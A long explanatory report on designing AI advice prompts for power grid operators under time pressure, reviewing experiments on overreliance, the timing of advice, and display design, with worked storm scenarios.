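Showing operators the facts doesn't guarantee that they will take them in. In the life-support experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

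The researchers then tested 88 other students with the most automated of the three aids. They stopped the simulation immediately after each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Of those who accepted it, some had not checked everything, others had checked but could not report what they had seen, and others had noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway.

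Each source of error needs a different remedy. If an operator doesn't check the crucial reading, the prompt can show it to her. If she looks at it without taking it in, a bare "78%, 20:50" won't help much, and the prompt should state the implication in words, such as "this reading is 25 minutes old, and Marsh may now be full". If she sees the contradiction but still defers to the machine, she may need better information about how often it is wrong. These remedies follow from the diagnosis of the errors, but the experiments did not test them.

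### A rule for choosing

The effect of advice on the average decision depends on four quantities. Let r be the share of advice that is correct. Let s be the share of decisions the operator gets right with a status display, a the share she gets right when she also has correct advice, and b the share she gets right when the advice is wrong. Advice improves the average when:

r × a + (1 − r) × b > s

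Rearranging this gives the lowest reliability at which advice is worth having:

r > (s − b) / (a − b)

The life-support experiment provides real numbers for a similar comparison, between a diagnosis and no aid. Unaided students were right 91% of the time. With the aid, students were right almost 100% of the time when it was correct and 57% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the aid improves average accuracy if it is right more than 79% of the time. It was right 18 times out of 19, so students did better with it overall, even though its one error misled nearly half of them. The calculation is rough, because people who had seen the aid fail more often would presumably have checked it more carefully.

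Here are three invented cases from the storm:

| Situation | Right with status only (s) | Right with correct advice (a) | Right with wrong advice (b) | Advice helps if it is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten minutes left, operator can check** | 85% | 98% | 60% | 66% of the time |
| **Ten minutes left, operator cannot check** | 85% | 98% | 10% | 85% of the time |
| **One minute left, operator cannot check** | 50% | 95% | 10% | 47% of the time |

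Advice doesn't need to be as reliable when the operator can check it, because she catches some of the mistakes. The same is true under time pressure, because she decides less well on her own. In the third case, even mediocre advice is better than none, though it would still lead to many bad decisions. If a decision falls in that row, the designer should first try to detect the problem earlier.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, even though some can't be undone. Suppose that in the first row the operator's own mistakes are mostly delays, but wrong advice could lead her to switch on a line while a repair crew is touching it. If a mistake caused by wrong advice does five times as much harm as one of her own, the advice has to be right more than 93% of the time instead of 66%.

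The value of r has to come from situations like the one in which the prompt will appear. A monitor that is right 97% of the time over a year could be right only 70% of the time in storms, when sensors fail and the network is in an unusual state. The icing experiment supports this, since wrong information did the most damage in unfamiliar conditions.

With those cautions, the choice for each type of decision comes down to this:

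- **Status with options** if the monitor's reliability in these conditions is unknown or below the break-even point. This should be the starting position for any new monitor.
- **A recommendation with its evidence** if testing has put reliability above that point and the operator has time to read the evidence and check it.
- **A command** only if there is no time to read reasons, the logic is narrow enough to test thoroughly, a needless action does little harm, and nobody else can issue a conflicting instruction.

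The same monitor can move between status, recommendation and command during an incident. If it loses contact with Marsh, it should replace its advice about Marsh with status information and a note explaining why the advice has gone. Otherwise the operator may take the missing advice as a sign that rerouting is a bad idea.

### What goes in the prompt

For line 7, the monitor is reliable enough to recommend an action, and the operator has time to check. A full prompt would contain the following:

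| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | "Line 6 is out and line 7 is at 112%. Choose how to relieve line 7." |
| **Deadline** | "Decide by 21:22. Line 7 disconnects at 21:26." |
| **Options** | "Reroute through Marsh (until 21:22), disconnect 8,000 customers (until 21:25), or wait for line 6." |
| **Evidence for rerouting** | "Marsh was at 78% of capacity at 20:50, and rerouting would add 15%." |
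| **Evidence against** | "That reading is 25 minutes old, and load nearby has risen since." |
| **Confidence** | "Overload on line 7: 99%. Room at Marsh: 80%." |
| **Advice** | "Phone Marsh for its current load. Reroute if it is below 85%." |
| **If nobody answers** | "The system calls the shift manager at 21:19 and disconnects 8,000 customers at 21:25." |

This prompt is just under a hundred words and takes perhaps half a minute to read, which is acceptable with seven minutes left. With one minute left, it should show only the decision, the deadline and the options, with the rest one touch away. Separate experiments have tested whether the advice should be on the screen from the start or appear later.

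The prompt gives two confidence figures because the operator would respond differently to doubt about each. If confidence that line 7 is overloaded is low, she should look at line 7. If confidence about Marsh is low, she should phone Marsh. A single figure of 79%, roughly the product of the two, would not show her where to look. The figures also need to be calibrated, so that about 80% of claims given 80% confidence turn out to be correct. A utility can check this from its logs. A general warning is a poor substitute because the life-support students knew their aid was imperfect and many followed it anyway.

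The evidence against an option is the part most likely to be left out, because a program can easily list only the facts that led to its answer. Designers can require the monitor to include the one fact that would most affect the decision if it turned out differently. For rerouting, that fact is the load at Marsh. The TADMUS display, which listed evidence for and against each threat rating, is a precedent. A long list of minor doubts would be nearly as bad as no list, since the operator would have to search it for the one that matters.

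The advice is conditional for the same reason. With "Phone Marsh, and reroute if it is below 85%", she can check the load in about a minute instead of relying on the monitor's guess, as she would with "Reroute through Marsh".

### When nobody answers

If the operator does not answer by 21:22 and the system does nothing, line 7 will disconnect automatically at 21:26. The designer therefore has to compare doing nothing with the other possible defaults.

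Suppose losing line 7 would cut off 30,000 customers, and overloading Marsh as well would cut off 60,000. The monitor estimates an 80% chance that Marsh has room.

| If nobody answers | Expected number of customers cut off |
|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | About 30,000 |
| **Reroute through Marsh** | 12,000 (a 20% chance of 60,000) |
| **Disconnect customers to relieve line 7** | 8,000 |

The prompt advises the operator to reroute, but if time runs out before she responds, the best default is to disconnect 8,000 customers. Rerouting is the better plan only because she can phone Marsh first. If she does, there is an 80% chance that she can reroute and nobody loses power, and a 20% chance that she has to disconnect the 8,000, so the expected number disconnected is 1,600. Without the call, the system should reroute only if the chance that Marsh has room is above about 87%, and here it is 80%. Designers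 who have the system carry out the recommended option when time runs out are assuming that the operator's check adds nothing.

The decision involves more than the expected number of customers who lose power. Someone among the 8,000 may depend on a breathing machine at home, and a utility may reasonably decide that only a person can deliberately cut customers off, even if that means accepting a larger blackout. Managers should make that decision in advance and in writing, because the operator needs to know what will happen if she doesn't respond.

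If the operator doesn't respond, she may be busy with transformer 3, she may have read the prompt and rejected it, or the screen may have failed. The prompt therefore needs a "take no action" button, so that the system doesn't treat a refusal as an absence. It also needs a way for her to signal that she is working on the problem. That signal should stop the call to the shift manager, but the action at 21:25 should still go ahead unless she cancels it separately. If the system can't confirm that the prompt reached a working screen, it should call the manager immediately instead of waiting until 21:19.

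An aid that acts unless the operator objects might also change how carefully she checks it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) on a similar life-support task. One aid carried out its repair unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. Participants with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only recommended actions, and they coped better when it later failed completely. In the 2012 experiment, the most automated aid waited for confirmation. Students with that aid ordered the correct repair about seven seconds sooner than the other aided groups and skipped more of the checks on the hardest faults.

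One explanation is that confirming early saved time, while hurrying gained nothing under the veto. But Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the veto result hard to interpret. Neither experiment tested what happens when the operator is too busy to look at the prompt at all, when a veto gives no protection. If an action can't be undone, such as switching on a line where a crew may be working, the system should never act just because the operator hasn't responded, however high its confidence.

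## Timing AI advice when the operator has little time

The full prompt for line 7 includes advice, which the operator reads before she has had time to form a plan of her own. The designer could show her the same advice at a different moment:

- **Advice first:** it appears with the rest of the prompt at 21:15.
- **Own judgement first:** she sees the status and the options and picks one. The advice then appears, and she can change her answer.
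- **Advice on request:** it stays behind a button until she asks for it.
- **Advice after a delay:** it appears by itself after a fixed time, such as 30 seconds.

Showing the AI's advice first is usually quickest. Designers who choose another order use some of the operator's seven minutes in the hope that she will catch more of the monitor's mistakes.

### Making people think before they accept

Many misdiagnoses come from hasty or biased reasoning by doctors who had the knowledge they needed. One remedy is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. A doctor might have to complete a checklist, pause before confirming a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative.

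Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people follow or ignore an AI based on a general impression of how good it is, and rarely examine each recommendation. If so, an explanation can raise people's trust even when they don't check whether it makes sense.

The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One version had no AI. Two versions showed a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing, which required participants to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

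Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with immediate advice, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a utility that chose its interface based on operators' preferences would probably choose the wrong one. Cognitive forcing was more beneficial for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

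Participants in that experiment had no deadline. A 30-second wait hardly matters to someone planning a meal, but an operator with four minutes to decide loses an eighth of that time.

### Sick aliens and a one-minute timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how a deadline changes decisions made with AI help. Online participants played doctors who had to prescribe one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens, using a different list of rules for each alien. In one puzzle, the alien has brain fog, a migraine, thirst and bloating, among other symptoms. Under its rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquillisers. Vitamins would also be a correct answer, but they account for fewer of the symptoms.

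The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. It gave a short reason with each recommendation, such as "low blood pressure", which participants could check against the rules.

Participants worked without AI, saw the AI's advice before answering, answered before seeing the advice, or did a random mixture of the three. Those under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers. The limit was only a recommendation, and participants could overrun it without a penalty. Those who answered before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to reconsider.

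In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks. Overreliance here means the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants accepted.

| | Score, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Overreliance, no clock | Score, with clock | Seconds per puzzle, with clock | Overreliance, with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
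| **Advice first** | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| **Own judgement first** | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| **Random mixture** | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

The order of advice and judgement made no significant difference without the clocks. With the clocks, participants who saw the advice first were 14 seconds quicker per puzzle than those who answered first, but they accepted significantly more bad recommendations. A likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner.

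Average scores barely differed between the two orders. Participants who relied more on the advice also accepted more of its good recommendations, and half of the recommendations counted as bad still earned half a point. Showing the advice first therefore looks better when the aim is to get through many tasks quickly. At these speeds, a participant who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score nearly 22 points, while one who answered first would finish 22 and score about 17. The extra speed doesn't help an operator who has one transformer to save and minutes to spare.

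The evidence that time pressure increases overreliance is less consistent than the table suggests. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute shifts with and without clocks. Overreliance on advice shown first was 56% with the clocks and 51% without, but the difference was not significant. People who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared, which may have hidden the effect. An operator who has just been through a rush might also hurry a decision that can wait.

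### Which participants needed slowing down

Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted bad recommendations, and called the more accepting half overreliers. A participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, so the tendency was fairly stable within a session. Personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly.

Under time pressure, overreliers did better with AI than people working alone, but no better than the AI alone. The other participants did better than both the AI alone and people working alone. This is partly true by definition, since people who reject bad advice tend to score higher. But the pattern held when the researchers sorted people by their reliance on the AI in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half.

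The two groups also responded differently to the timing of the advice. On hard puzzles in the random mixture, overreliers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first. On easy puzzles, seeing the advice first made overreliers faster without changing their accuracy. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are better used to generate ideas than to set policy.

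The team tested one such idea in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025). To identify overreliers quickly, the researchers used probe questions, in which the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong. In the first experiment, with 147 people, two probes were enough to classify participants with 92% accuracy. Easy puzzles made better probes, because even careful people may follow bad advice on hard ones.

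The 92% may be too high. The paper's introduction describes it as predicting behaviour on later puzzles, but the method section defines overreliers by their behaviour over the whole first half of the session, including the probes.

In the second experiment, 526 people answered two probes, which took about six minutes, and then received one of four kinds of assistance. The personalised version gave overreliers advice first when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain, and it nearly always gave the other participants advice first. The mismatched version gave each group the assistance meant for the other. A third version gave everyone advice first, and a fourth chose at random between advice first, own judgement first and no advice.

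| | Overreliers: score relative to the AI | Overreliers: seconds | Others: score relative to the AI | Others: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personalised** | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| **Mismatched** | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 |
| **Always advice first** | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |
| **Random** | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 |

Personalised assistance significantly improved scores for overreliers, but not for participants overall. It also slowed participants who weren't overreliers by 7 to 11 seconds compared with the mismatched version and with always giving advice first.

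The mismatched version gave careful participants the assistance meant for overreliers, which hid advice whenever the AI was uncertain. The careful participants were quick, scored about as well as with any other version, and rated this one the most helpful. That assistance therefore suited both groups, and a designer could give it to everyone without classifying users first.

Hiding uncertain advice worked so well partly because the simulated AI was "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong. A real monitor will sometimes be confident and wrong, and this method won't help in those cases. When advice is hidden, the prompt would need a note explaining why, as it would when the monitor loses contact with Marsh.

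Swaroop and colleagues think the tendency used to sort operators into types may depend on the task and on the person's day, so a label from a June training session could be wrong in January. Utilities should not send an operator false advice during a storm to update the label.

### Higher stakes and more persuasive explanations

Online participants have little to lose, and people might treat advice more carefully if mistakes had consequences for them. The first version of *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) supported this, with a subtitle stating that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decisions.

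Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Some received a fixed payment. Others would lose 80 cents of a bonus for each mistake on a high-stakes review and 10 cents for each mistake on a low-stakes one. The main analysis covered 85 people, who had no time limit.

People facing the 80-cent penalty were significantly more likely than those on fixed pay to abandon a wrong answer when the AI was right, but they were no better at rejecting the AI's wrong verdicts. People facing the 10-cent penalty were significantly worse than those on fixed pay at rejecting wrong verdicts. Another 76 people also saw explanations that highlighted words in the review. Among them, the benefit of the 80-cent penalty was no longer significant, and those facing the 10-cent penalty again accepted more wrong verdicts than those on fixed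 pay.

Even the first version therefore had mixed results, despite its positive title. The effects were tiny, and overall accuracy stayed at 48% or 49% in every condition, about the same as guessing. The researchers had also chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which left participants little to gain by trusting it more.

The revised version added time limits, a second kind of pressure. It now reports complex interactions that can make people's use of advice better or worse, rather than a general improvement. Neither version supports relying on the seriousness of an emergency to keep operators critical of the advice. The ten-cent result also hints at a risk in labelling prompts "low priority", since operators may accept whatever advice comes with them.

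### Soldiers, strike planners and pilots

Professionals differ from online workers in ways that could change the drawbacks of each order. The puzzles put all the necessary information on the screen and were new to everyone. An experienced operator may recognise an overload and think of rerouting within seconds, in which case answering first would add much less than 14 seconds. But Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Fogliato and others suggesting that experts who have already made up their minds may pay less attention to the advice, even when it is right.

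In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios the right choice was clear. In others, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, but holding back would endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds. They worked alone in half of the conditions, and in the other half an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario.

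The researchers expected the shorter time limit to increase overreliance, but their results don't show whether it did. They analysed how often participants attacked, and the only effect they report is that of the scenario: 96% attacked when an attack was clearly justified, 2% when it was clearly wrong and 60% in the dilemmas. Even if neither the time limit nor the AI changed the total number of attacks, participants could still have followed bad advice, because attacks wrongly recommended by the AI would be offset by cases where it wrongly advised against attacking. To test their hypothesis, the researchers would have to count how often participants accepted wrong recommendations.

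Participants felt less responsible with the AI, rating their responsibility at 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. The four-second limit lowered the rating from 73 to 71. That two-point drop is weak evidence about whether participants checked the advice, though Salatino and colleagues treat it as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance.

They also summarise two experiments that measured the use of advice more directly. In Rieger and Manzey (2022), participants searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. They performed worse with the shorter limit, with or without an automated aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions and caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. These results are consistent with the main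 alien experiment, though none of these experiments compared showing the advice at different times.

When advice comes only on request, people in a hurry may forget to ask for it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 16 people, mostly students, matched missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or press a button for an automatic plan, which broke no firm rules but was usually not the best available. Each session lasted five minutes. In the high-pressure session, new orders reversed all the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

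Participants had twice the odds of using the button more often under pressure, and performance didn't differ significantly between sessions. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best performer in the high-pressure session asked for the automatic plan, accepted most of it and improved one pair of assignments. One success among only 16 people is anecdotal evidence, but it shows how advice on request can work when someone knows in advance what the button is good for.

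Pilots have objected to judging each recommendation as it comes, which is the idea behind all these experiments. In Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), airline pilots said that they would not trust an AI blindly but did not want to question it case by case either. Reviewing a finished answer takes attention away from their own reasoning, especially when the situation is complicated. Zhang concludes that an AI should support the steps that lead to a decision, such as comparing airports for a diversion, and make any recommendation towards the end.

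In his laboratory experiments, people also relied on AI less appropriately when decisions were hard. In one experiment with 200 online participants, explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but helped less as the decisions got harder. People need some idea of the answer to notice that an explanation is wrong. This is a good reason to let the operator look at line 7 before the monitor shows its assessment, if she has time.

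Together, the experiments make it plausible that a hurried professional who sees advice first will accept more bad advice, but they don't show how much more. The 14 seconds and the 15-point difference in overreliance come from people solving alien puzzles, so a utility would need its own figures from a simulator.

### Ten seconds, four minutes and 40 minutes

To compare advice first with own judgement first, a designer can calculate how much time the operator spends for each bad recommendation she avoids accepting:

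time per bad acceptance avoided = extra time per decision ÷ (share of advice that is bad × reduction in overreliance)

With the puzzle figures and a monitor that is wrong 10% of the time, this is 14 ÷ (0.10 × 0.15), or about 16 minutes. If the monitor is wrong 40% of the time, it falls to about four minutes. The calculation is biased towards answering first because it leaves out the good advice that people may reject after committing themselves. It also counts every second as equally valuable, though the extra 14 seconds hardly matter if the operator has time to spare and no other prompt waiting.

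The choice therefore depends mainly on how much of the decision window is spare:

| Time to decide | When to show advice | If she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| **10 seconds** | Immediately | The default agreed in advance takes effect |
| **4 minutes** | After she picks an option | It appears after one minute |
| **40 minutes** | On request, after she has seen the evidence | It appears 15 minutes before the deadline |

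Suppose the voltage around Harbour substation is collapsing, and disconnecting 2,000 customers within ten seconds would save the rest of the district. The extra step in the alien experiment took more than ten seconds on average, and a button for requesting advice would give the operator one more thing to remember. The interface has to give its advice first, as a command if it meets the conditions for one.

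The prompt about transformer 3 appears at 21:40, with a safe deadline of 21:42 and a final deadline of 21:44. It shows the oil temperature and the options, and the operator picks one. If her choice matches the monitor's advice, it goes ahead without another click. If it doesn't, the prompt shows the advice and the fact supporting it, such as a high load on the other transformer. The advice appears at 21:41 even if she hasn't picked anything, which leaves her a minute before the safe deadline.

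An operator who answers before seeing the AI's advice needs time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and others in which people with less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied less on the advice. If the advice arrives at the last second, the operator may keep her first answer. When several urgent prompts are waiting, the designer should show the advice first, because time spent on one decision leaves less for the next. No experiment cited here tested this combination of rules, so operators should try it in a simulator first.

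The operator has forty minutes, until 22:20, to decide about the sagging line. Once she has dealt with the transformer, the prompt shows her the line's temperature and height and lets her see how far the line would rise if she moved a tenth of its load. She can ask for a recommendation at any point, and if she hasn't asked by 22:05, it appears automatically. If another fault cuts the time left to ten minutes, the monitor should show the recommendation immediately.

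An operator who meets all three timings in one night is in a similar position to the participants who got a random mixture. In the first alien experiment, participants under time pressure scored lower with the mixture (0.65) than with either fixed order (0.72 and 0.75). The second experiment did not replicate this, but among participants without time pressure, those who sometimes saw advice first relied on it more than those who always saw it first. Timing that depends on the time left is easier to learn than random timing, but operators should still practise with it, and the prompt should state when advice will appear ("Advice at 21:41").

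## Keeping the wider situation and the withheld findings visible

With the strict threshold, the storm monitor withholds about 390 of its 400 findings an hour, and it will be wrong about some of them. The strongest objection to decision prompts is that operators can't challenge the findings they aren't shown.

Even if the monitor withholds nothing important, a series of separate prompts may not give the operator an understanding of the whole grid. Suppose that between 00:10 and 00:40 three prompts each ask her how to relieve an overloaded piece of equipment, and each time she moves load onto line 2. The line starts at 80% of its rating, and each move adds six percentage points. Each decision is sound because the line has room at the time. But none of the prompts is about line 2 itself, and by 00:40 it is at 98%, so the next fault nearby will overload it. Similarly, people in the drone study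 caught more problems with selective alerts but understood the situation no better afterwards.

A dashboard would have shown line 2 climbing. It also helps with faults that aren't on the list of decisions, because an operator who can see the state of the grid may notice something odd before anyone has identified the fault. It helps at a change of shift too, because a log of past prompts doesn't show the incoming operator the current state of the grid or which lines have no spare capacity.

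### More reports, no faster decisions

An interface could show the operator everything relevant and leave her to sort it out. *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making* (Marusich et al., 2016) tested whether people can use extra information when all of it is relevant to the task.

In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory sent four units around a map to capture hidden targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and participants received one, five or nine text reports of its position. Each report had a 50% chance of being right and was otherwise wrong by one square. Combining reports could therefore reveal the exact position. For example, if one report put the target at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8. All the reports stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorise them.

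Participants took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and the differences were not significant. A program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster with five reports than with one. So the extra reports contained useful information, but people working at that pace couldn't use it.

The second experiment used 28 pairs of students. One member of each pair read the reports and marked likely positions, and the other sent out the units. In half the pairs, each partner saw only what their own role required, while in the other half both saw everything. Seeing everything made no significant difference to capture times, but it lowered people's ratings of their own situation awareness (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and their trust in their partner (3.42 against 3.76). Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the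 ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. They also found that pairs took longer in rounds where the player sending out units sometimes acted well ahead of the player marking positions and sometimes well behind, which suggests that some players were trying to do both jobs.

An operator who sees the monitor's raw findings may be similarly tempted to redo its sorting. That might be worth the time if the monitor sorts badly, a case the experiment did not test.

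The second experiment also varied what pairs knew about the two sources, one of which was right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took about 28% longer to capture a target when the reliability labels were swapped than when there were no labels. Correct labels gave no significant improvement over no labels. Designers should therefore mark findings as "reliable sensor" or "unreliable sensor" only if they are sure the labels are correct.

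### Numbers and shapes at a glance

How much an operator can take from an overview depends on its format as well as its size. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained 20 students to tell which of four states a system was in from the values of four variables. Half saw the values as four numbers, and the others saw a single polygon whose shape depended on them. The researchers then limited each student's viewing time to 100%, 50% and 25% of the average time that student had needed at the end of training.

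| Viewing time | Correct with numbers | Correct with the polygon |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited (training)** | 98% | 93% |
| **100% of usual time** | 90% | 81% |
| **50%** | 88% | 80% |
| **25%** | 58% | 73% |

Students did better with numbers than with the polygon until time became very short, when accuracy with numbers collapsed. Accuracy fell less with the polygon because students could recognise its shape without reading each value. But when the values lay close to the border between two states, students with the polygon made more mistakes at every time limit, while those with numbers did about equally well on clear and unclear cases until the tightest limit.

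The polygon group was also much faster to begin with (1.8 seconds against 3.7), so the same percentage gave it less time. But the shortest viewing time reported for the polygon, 599 milliseconds, is about a third of its usual time rather than a quarter, which may make its results look slightly better than they should. The viewing times are much shorter than a seven-minute decision, but they are close to the time an operator spends glancing at an overview while she is busy with a prompt.

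Coury and Boulette suggest using both formats. On the grid overview, each line could have a bar that fills towards its limit, with the figure printed beside it. The operator can see at a glance that line 2 is nearly full, and read whether it is at 93% or 98% if the difference matters.

### Drawing the limits of safe operation

Bars and numbers still leave the operator to work out how the readings relate. *Ecological interface design* draws those relations on the screen, including the limits within which the process is safe. Vicente and Rasmussen, who developed the approach, objected to control rooms that give each sensor its own indicator, because what the operator needs to know usually depends on several readings together.

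In *Ecological interface design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set two goals for an interface. It should not make people think harder than the task requires, and it should support all three ways they control a system: practised skill, known rules, and reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. This reasoning matters most for unforeseen faults, when there is no rule to follow.

The approach can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated because the limits come from physics rather than from a list of past incidents. Suppose two lines feed a substation that is delivering 90 megawatts to customers. One line's meter reads 50 megawatts and the other's reads zero. Power in has to equal power out (ignoring small losses), so 40 megawatts are unaccounted for. A display that draws the two totals side by side shows this gap, so the operator can see the error even if nobody has written a rule for faulty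 meters. She would see the same gap if the records had left out a third line.

The same approach suits the choice about line 7. A panel could plot the loading of line 7 against the loading at Marsh substation, with a box around the combinations that are safe for both. At 21:15 the point is outside the box, with line 7 at 112% and Marsh at 78%. An arrow shows that rerouting would bring line 7 back within its limit and raise Marsh to 93%, which is inside the box. If Marsh is really at 95% and the panel has the current reading, the arrow ends outside the box, at 110%, and the operator can see that rerouting won't work even if the system recommends it. But if the panel uses the 25-minute-old reading, the arrow will end inside the box and mislead her.

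### Helicopter pilots and a gap in the weather

A simulator experiment shows what limits on a screen can and can't do. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, asked eight helicopter pilots to fly between targets, avoiding bad weather and saving fuel. The pilots used three displays in turn:

- a plain map of the targets and the weather
- the map with one recommended route, the shortest safe one with a single turn
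- the map with an ecological overlay, which shaded every safe place to make a single turn and drew ellipses to show how many extra kilometres each would cost

The researchers then created two situations the software could not handle. In one, the best route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the software ignored it when calculating routes.

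Each display faced 16 of these decisions. Pilots found the best route in 14 with the plain map, 14 with the ecological overlay and only six with the recommended route. All eight flew through the gap with the plain map, but only two did so when a recommendation led around it. When the new weather appeared, the recommended route visibly crossed it. Half the pilots still went round on the side the recommendation had suggested, which was the longer way. (The effect of the display was significant for the gap, but for the new weather it fell short after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.)

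The pilots still preferred the recommendation, even when it was plainly wrong. Their ratings of their own situation awareness did not differ significantly between displays. Friesen and colleagues point out that people rating their own awareness can't account for what they never noticed. An operator saying she feels well informed is therefore no evidence that a filter is working.

Pilots could see the whole map throughout, but this did not protect them from being swayed by a recommendation drawn on it. This is a reason to keep advice in the control room's prompt and off the overview, since a highlighted path through Marsh on the grid map could stop the operator from noticing a better one.

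The ecological overlay did no better than the plain map, but with eight pilots the study could have detected only a large benefit. Several pilots found the overlay hard to learn or laborious to use. Its shaded area also left out the new weather, because the software that calculated it had no data on that weather either. In a doctoral thesis, Friesen proposes that giving operators information support instead of decision support increases both their workload and their resilience to unexpected events. The results with the recommended route fit the claim about resilience, but workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

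*Ecological* displays began in process control to help operators cope with events the designers had not anticipated, and later spread to other safety-critical work. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) discusses the usability concerns that followed. A utility could reasonably start with a plain, well-organised overview, which served the pilots just as well. It could then add panels such as the power balance one at a time if they help operators find more faults in a simulator.

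### Four layers on one desk

The operator needs the prompt for speed and the wider view for everything the prompt leaves out. A layered screen gives her both, provided that the layers don't compete for her attention:

| Layer | What it contains | When it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | One decision, its deadline and its options | While the decision is open |
| **Overview** | Every main line and transformer, its loading against its limit, and what is out of service | Always |
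| **Evidence** | The readings behind the prompt, their age and recent history | One touch away, beside the prompt |
| **Withheld log** | Every finding the monitor did not announce, with the reason | One touch away, searchable by place and equipment |

Ernst and colleagues followed a similar order in a planning display for pilots, based on a concept from DLR, the German aerospace centre. They wanted pilots to understand the proposed plans quickly and choose one, and to analyse them more thoroughly if they had time.

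The overview should keep everything in the same place all night. An operator who knows that line 6 is at the top left can check it in a second, but if the monitor rearranges the screen by importance, the operator has to search for it. The overview should also take its data directly from the sensors. If the monitor wrongly classes line 6 as restored and the overview copies that label, both screens are wrong. If the overview instead shows the current in the line, which is zero, the operator may notice the contradiction.

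Evidence described as "one touch away" should take only one touch to open. *Time Stress Effects on Two Menu Selection Systems* (1987) compared a broad menu with few levels to a narrow menu with many. Inexperienced users were faster and made fewer errors with the broad menu. Time stress made them slower and less accurate. Trained operators would navigate nested screens better than beginners, but perhaps not at 21:20 with two minutes left. The evidence should open next to the prompt without covering the deadline.

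The log is useful only if the reasons are specific. "Low priority" tells the operator nothing that she could disagree with. Here are five entries from the storm:

| Finding | Reason for withholding it | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Line 6 tripped** | Monitor believes it is back in service | No current a minute later |
| **Communications link to Marsh down** | No listed decision depends on it | Any prompt that offers Marsh as an option |
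| **Rural line may trip** | Scores 9, and interrupting now would cost 20 | Operator finishes switching transformer 3 |
| **Transformer 5 has faulty fans** | Operator heard at the 22:00 briefing | Change of shift |
| **Unusual pattern of small voltage dips** | Matches nothing on the list | Nothing; a person must look at it |

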